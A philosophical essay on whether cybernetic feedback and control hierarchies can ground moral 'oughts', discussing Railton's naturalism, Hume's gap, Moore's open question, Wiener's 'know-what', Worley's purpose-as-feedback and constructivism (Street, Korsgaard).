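Railton gives an example in which such an "ought" explains an event. A roof collapsed because its rafters were only 2×6s, and with that much snow they ought to have been at least 2×8s (timbers nominally two inches thick and eight deep), which are about three quarters stronger in bending. Railton rewrites the "ought" as a conditional: if a roof of that design is to bear that load, it must have rafters of at least that size. The explanation works because builders want roofs that stay up, there are fairly definite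 facts about what this requires, and roofs that don't meet the requirements tend to collapse. But a film crew that wanted the roof to collapse on cue could use the same facts to conclude that the rafters ought to be 2×6s.

The word "good" can have an equally limited sense in cybernetics. *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (Alicea, Hough and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the Every Good Regulator Theorem, a classic result about how a regulator can match the behaviour of the system it regulates. A good regulator in this sense is an effective one, so the casino's air conditioning could be a good regulator whatever one thinks of gambling.

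### Hume's gap and Moore's question

The philosopher David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how the second follows from the first. It is hard to see how a conclusion about what anyone ought to do could follow from premises that contain no "ought". Adding the premise that whatever a control system holds constant ought to stay constant would fill the gap in the casino's case, but that premise itself contains an "ought", and the casino's critics have no reason to accept it.

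The philosopher G. E. Moore made a related argument about definitions in *Principia Ethica* (1903). Suppose "good" is defined as "what a healthy control hierarchy maintains". Asking whether what such a hierarchy maintains is good should then be as silly as asking whether bachelors are unmarried. Yet it seems to be a real question, even for someone who understands the words and knows everything about the hierarchy. We can ask it about any regulated state. For example, we can ask whether it is good that the body of a dying patient in agony still holds itself at 37 °C. Moore concluded that "good" doesn't mean the same as any description of this kind.

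### Water and H2O

Naturalists, who think that goodness belongs to the world that science studies, can accept Moore's point about meaning and still disagree with him about what goodness is. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H2O, because the two expressions differ in meaning, yet chemists found by experiment that water is H2O. Sinclair (2006), in *Two Kinds of Naturalism in Ethics*, explains that Railton's definitions are likewise proposals about what goodness and rightness are. We should judge them by whether they capture most of what we use the words for and whether they help explain anything. Railton grants that people can always ask whether something that fits his definition is really good, since nobody can prove a definition.

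This reply deals with Moore's argument, but it doesn't explain why we should act on the facts it identifies. Learning that the liquid in a glass is H2O doesn't settle whether to drink it. Similarly, if we discovered that "good" refers to a certain kind of well-regulated state, we could still wonder whether to pursue that state.

Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, develops this worry in response to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defends the view that there are facts about value and that we know many of them. Clarke-Doane mostly agrees but thinks such facts can't settle what to do. Suppose that, in an emergency, killing one person would save five. One community uses "ought" for a property that killing the one has. Another uses it for a different property that sparing the one has, which Clarke-Doane calls ought-twin. A visitor who knew everything about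 both properties could still wonder which to act on. Saying that we ought to do what we ought doesn't help, because we also ought-twin to do what we ought-twin.

One might answer that anyone who knows what they ought to do, all things considered, has already settled what to do. Clarke-Doane replies that if "settling" is just another fact, it has a twin too. If it is a commitment, then a commitment ends the deliberation, not knowledge. A control hierarchy roughly illustrates the second possibility, because even a perfectly accurate measurement leads to no action without a reference value to compare it with. But if Clarke-Doane is right, the problem affects every theory on which "ought" states a fact, so feedback theories are no worse off than the others.

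### Counting everyone's interests

Railton builds his account of moral rightness on people's objective interests, such as Lonnie's interest in clear fluids. He observes that moral judgements concern more than one person's interests, and that the strongest party's interests don't automatically win. He therefore identifies what is morally right with what it would be rational to approve of if we had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected.

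Suppose the swindler takes £50,000 from a pensioner. He gets a better car, and she can no longer pay for the carer who helps her wash and dress. Railton would compare their interests by asking which we would care more about satisfying if we knew all about both lives. Most of us would presumably choose the pensioner's, so the theft is wrong even if it is good for the swindler.

Railton bases the equal counting of people's interests on what he thinks is distinctive about moral judgement, not on feedback, and he says that he is defending a particular moral theory. Someone who counted only the interests of relatives or fellow citizens could accept all the same facts about people's interests and reach different conclusions.

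The theory also doesn't guarantee that the swindler has a reason to stop. Hume imagined a "sensible knave" who cheats whenever it benefits him. Railton's knave can say "Yes, my attitude is unjust" and then ask why he should care, without misunderstanding justice. Railton holds that people's reasons depend on their ends, so a rational person may have no reason to be moral. Railton still thinks the knave morally ought to be just, because what is right depends on everyone's interests.

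Railton compares this with logic. A man who has confused two old acquaintances in his memory may believe contradictory things about one of them. He may have no practical reason to look for the contradiction, but logically he ought not to hold both beliefs. The comparison shows that a standard can apply to people who have no reason to care about it, though many will want morality to give people a reason to follow it as well. Railton suggests changing society so that morality more often serves people's ends, instead of trying to prove that it serves everyone's already. For example, a bank that delays large transfers for a day makes swindling less profitable without having to convince anyone that swindling is wrong.

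### Discontent as feedback

Railton thinks that societies can learn what is right somewhat as Lonnie learned to drink 7-Up. When a society ignores a group's interests, it risks unrest. Morale may fall and officials may lose authority even while everyone still believes the society is just. If the group and its allies then press for change, the resulting norms may give their interests more weight. Railton's examples include rebellions against the feudal estates and movements for voting rights, religious freedom and collective bargaining.

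Railton expects this mechanism to work best where nearly everyone has similar interests and could harm the others, as with rules against theft, violence and breaking promises. It works badly where power is very unequal. Plantation slavery in the New World, for example, began late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Railton calls his own account of history sketchy and simple-minded. He claims only that, in some circumstances, there could be an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can organise.

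This feedback system has a poor sensor. Suppose the pressure a group exerts is its frustration multiplied by its ability to protest. Farm labourers with a frustration of 8 and an ability of 0.1 exert a pressure of 0.8, while merchants with a frustration of 2 and an ability of 0.9 exert 1.8. A government that responds only to pressure will help the merchants first. Children and future generations exert no pressure, so their interests count only if other people take them up, as Railton acknowledges.

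A government can also reduce the pressure by banning meetings, much as the worker at the nitroglycerin factory lowered the reading by holding the thermometer under the cold tap. People protest when they lose unjust privileges too. In 1860 and 1861, eleven American states left the Union, mainly to protect slavery. Discontent is some evidence that people aren't getting what they want or need, but we need a separate standard to decide whether they should get it.

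### Explaining unrest without moral facts

If injustice causes unrest, then moral facts help to explain history, which would be a reason to believe in them. Sinclair argues that Railton hasn't shown that moral facts explain anything in this way. For example, someone might claim that a society is unstable because its institutions are wrong. Following Railton, we can say that institutions are wrong if fully informed people who counted everyone equally would disapprove of them. But a glass's fragility can explain why it broke only if someone actually dropped it. Likewise, the disapproval these people would feel can explain unrest only if they exist and actually disapprove, and there are hardly any such people.

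Perhaps the wrongness is instead whatever feature of the institutions would earn this disapproval. Railton attributes unrest to discounting a group's interests, and Sinclair considers three things that "discounting" could mean.

| Meaning of "discounting" interests | Could this be what wrongness is? | Does it explain unrest? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving them unmet | No, because even the best policy may leave some interests unmet | Yes |
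| Not counting them equally in decisions | Perhaps | No, because a rich society might consider only high earners and still meet everyone's interests |
| Both | Perhaps | Yes, but only because the interests are unmet |

Sinclair therefore thinks unmet interests are the whole explanation. He adds that knowing the government considered their interests will hardly console people whose interests are still unmet. That may be too hasty, since people often accept losing an election but riot when someone stops them from voting. Even so, their belief that they had no say would explain the riot, whether or not it was true.

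Sinclair leaves open whether rightness is a natural property. He thinks a naturalist could keep Railton's definition but give up the idea that rightness directly explains social change. It would be enough if facts about rightness could sometimes explain why people come to believe them. This seems sensible, because whether slavery was wrong never depended on how much unrest it caused.

### Purpose as feedback

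Gordon Seidoh Worley, who writes online about knowledge and AI, argues in *The Purpose of Purpose* that purpose is just feedback aimed at a target. As evidence, Worley says we can find feedback whenever something seems to have a purpose, though sometimes only in the process that produced it. A spoon contains no feedback loop, but the person who designed it was part of one. Feedback shapes a machine-learning model during training, even though the model may later run without it. Worley describes norms, the "ought" of ethics, as purposes "seen through a particular lens".

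Purpose is also supposed to solve a problem about knowledge. We need a method to tell whether a claim is true, but we seem to need some known truths to tell whether the method works. Worley proposes adopting assumptions that help us achieve what we care about. *Review of Fundamental Uncertainty*, a response to Worley's book, objects that truth and usefulness are different concepts, and that if we keep them separate, it is hard to show that truth depends on what we care about. We can make the same objection about purpose and goodness.

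A protection racket is a simple test of Worley's theory. Suppose a gang keeps its weekly takings near £10,000 by breaking windows when shopkeepers fall behind and stopping when they pay. This is negative feedback, so the gang has a purpose by Worley's definition. If norms are just purposes, it is a norm that the shopkeepers pay. But they ought to pay only in the engineer's sense that they must if the gang is to get its money.

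In *What is "Meaningness"*, an online dialogue with a writer called SpectrumDT, Worley judges norms by how well they help people live the lives they want. Nearly everyone wants things like safety, love and autonomy. A community considering a norm against gossip could adopt it for a while and see whether people became happier and safer. The gang's racket would do badly on such a test. But the test takes into account the shopkeepers' purposes as well as the gang's, and nothing in the gang's feedback loop requires that.

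In the same dialogue, Worley says that people's ultimate purposes are survival and reproduction. SpectrumDT, who needed some persuading to have even one child, doubts this. Worley answers that people needn't feel these purposes, because evolution can explain why they care about other things, such as their own well-being. That may explain where people's concerns came from, but Worley also accepts that there is "no right answer about what you should care about". Worley's norms therefore seem conditional, like the "ought" about the rafters, though they depend on aims that nearly everyone shares. They give the gang no reason to stop if it doesn't share those aims.

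A society in which everyone seems content is a harder test. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (revised edition 1954), Wiener quotes a 1948 review of *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* by Père Dubarle, a Dominican friar. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would collect data on markets and opinion and work out the state's best move. He thought such a system could be stable only if most people were too ignorant to resist a skilled manipulator or willingly left decisions to a privileged few. The result might be a state that could keep the masses happy on average only by deliberate injustice, which he called "a world worse than hell for every clear mind".

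A survey in Dubarle's state might find that people were happy and felt safe, so its norms could pass much of Worley's test, though perhaps not the part about autonomy. Railton could object more strongly that people whom the state keeps ignorant may want things that don't match their objective interests. Neither objection implies that the state is badly regulated, and better regulation would only make it harder to escape.

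### Know-how and know-what

Wiener didn't think people could learn what to aim at from cybernetics, the science he had named. Americans were proud of their "know-how", he wrote, but had too little "know-what", by which we decide what our purposes should be. He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested in its mechanism, not the music it played.

Wiener also retold *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives exactly that sum as compensation for his son's death at work. He warned that a decision-making machine that couldn't learn would follow its instructions just as literally, while one that could learn might make decisions we would never accept. He thought armies and corporations posed the same danger because they use people as parts of a machine. In his view, people remain responsible for the choice between good and evil even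 if they let a machine make it. In *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964), he associated control with power, and the evaluation of human purposes with ethics.

Wiener thought facts were relevant to this choice. He agreed with Dubarle that cybernetics needed anthropologists and philosophers, and wrote that anyone who wants to control people must know what purposes they have by nature. The father in the story would have made a different wish if he had known how it would come true. But this knowledge would have changed his mind only because he already cared more about his son than about the money. It is less clear how people can judge what they care about most.

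### Revising one's highest aims

In a control hierarchy, no higher system sets the highest reference values. Powers's reorganisation might change them at random until some bodily error disappeared. That would explain how someone came to have new aims, but not show whether those aims were better. Wiener pointed out that a learning chess machine without the rules of chess built in as constraints might turn into a machine for a totally different task. If we judged it by the new task, the change would look like progress.

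Suppose Ruth, a surgeon, has always put her career first and now wonders whether she should. If she judges her career by some further aim, that aim is really her highest, and she can ask the same question about it. If she judges it by nothing, her choice seems arbitrary. She may conclude that she needs a standard from outside her own aims.

Constructivists disagree. *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (Street, 2010) describes constructivism in terms of the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values things. Roughly, Ruth has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has one would survive scrutiny in the light of her other values. She can therefore question any of her values without stepping outside all of them at once, just as someone can check any answer in a crossword against the words that cross it. For example, she values honesty but notices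 that she has been playing down her complication rates to protect her reputation. She became a surgeon to be useful but has lately been choosing patients for the prestige. These are grounds for giving her career less priority, even though she can question honesty and usefulness in turn.

This kind of coherence requires more than control systems that don't conflict. If the two machines in the shared office were both set to 20 °C, they would never work against each other, but neither would have a reason to do anything. Ruth's values include judgements about what is worth doing, and these can count against a reference value even when it strongly affects her behaviour, as when a smoker judges a craving to be worthless. To use the constructivist answer, a control theorist would have to explain what turns a reference value into such a judgement.

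Many different sets of values could each be coherent, just as a crossword grid without clues could be filled with many different sets of words that fit together. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer. Street accepts that such a person would have reason to torture people, though real human beings are very unlike him. Korsgaard, also a constructivist, thinks that anyone who acts for reasons is already committed to moral principles, so even this Caligula would be making a mistake. Street doubts that merely valuing things commits anyone to moral principles.

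Conflicting values are also a problem for constructivism. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that the view implausibly implies that people with such values have no reason to choose any of their options. Suppose Ruth judges that she must take a post abroad and also that she must stay with her dying father, and none of her other values settles the matter. It would be strange to conclude that she has no reason to do either.

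If this problem has a solution, coherence may be enough for Ruth to decide which of her goals are worth having. It doesn't follow that anyone else has reason to respect them. A gangster with perfectly coherent values could have reason to break shopkeepers' windows even though they would have reason to call the police. Railton could add that the gangster morally ought to stop, but the gangster, like Hume's knave, could still ask what reason that gives him.
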